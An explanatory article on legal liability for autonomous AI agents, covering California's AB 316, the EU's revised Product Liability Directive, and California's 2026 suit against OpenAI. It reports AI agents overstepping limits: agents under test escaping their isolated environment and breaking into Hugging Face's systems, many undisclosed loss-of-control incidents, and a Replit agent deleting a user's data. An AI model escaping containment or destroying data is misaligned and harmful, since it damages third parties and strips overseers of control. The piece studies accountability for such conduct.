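A California law, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

Under the law, the person suing still has to prove a claim, such as negligence, against a particular developer or user. Defendants may present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how far others were at fault. If Lemkin's data had been lost for good and a customer had sued, Replit could not have argued as a defense that the agent acted on its own, but it could have argued that somebody else shared the fault, for example by running an experiment on live data.

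A developer therefore cannot use the agent's autonomy as an excuse, but the autonomy may still come up as a fact. The developer might argue that no reasonable company could have predicted what the agent did. The law allows this argument about foreseeability, but it is close to saying that the agent acted by itself, and courts will have to distinguish the two. The argument should be harder to win if the agent often behaves unexpectedly, since the developer has then been warned that it is unpredictable.

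### The EU's product rules

Manufacturers of defective products are already liable in the EU without proof that they were careless. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, software, including AI systems, is a product. The developer of an AI agent is therefore liable as its manufacturer if a defect in the agent causes a kind of harm that the directive covers. A company that substantially modifies the product can also become liable as a manufacturer, and an importer can be liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU.

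The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can presume a defect or a link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person shows that the defect or link is likely. This helps people who cannot inspect the inside of an AI model.

Under the directive, a product's autonomy counts against its manufacturer. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or gain new features after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer may escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although EU countries can remove that defence in some circumstances.

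Under the directive, individuals can claim only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and not for property or data used purely for professional purposes. A company whose agent wiped a business database would have to rely on a contract or national law instead, as would a traveller who lost money because of a chatbot's wrong answer about fares. A firm that only uses somebody else's faulty agent is usually not the manufacturer, so claims against it also depend mostly on national law.

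### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the agents. No customer had given them a task, and no outside company had deployed them.

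The suit concerns OpenAI's own conduct. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to protect the public. The state claims violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares.

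Part of the case is about what OpenAI told the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. A company could be liable for misleading people about its safety practices even if its agents had never harmed anyone.

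The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, the return of money improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each proven violation, so the total would depend on how many violations the court counted. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders and the claim on its profits could matter more than the penalty.

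The complaint describes AI agents as systems that perform tasks with limited human direction. The state argues that OpenAI should have guarded against what such systems might do when nobody was directing them. If OpenAI replied that the agents had acted on their own, it would come close to admitting the charge. AB 316 would probably also bar that defence, although the law refers to harm to "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the state, acting for the public.

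OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the break-in. Later safeguards may persuade a judge that sweeping orders are unnecessary, but they do not show that the earlier ones were adequate. The fact that other labs face the same problem could help OpenAI if this shows that nobody knew how to prevent such escapes. It could also hurt OpenAI, because the company could have foreseen a danger that the whole industry had identified.
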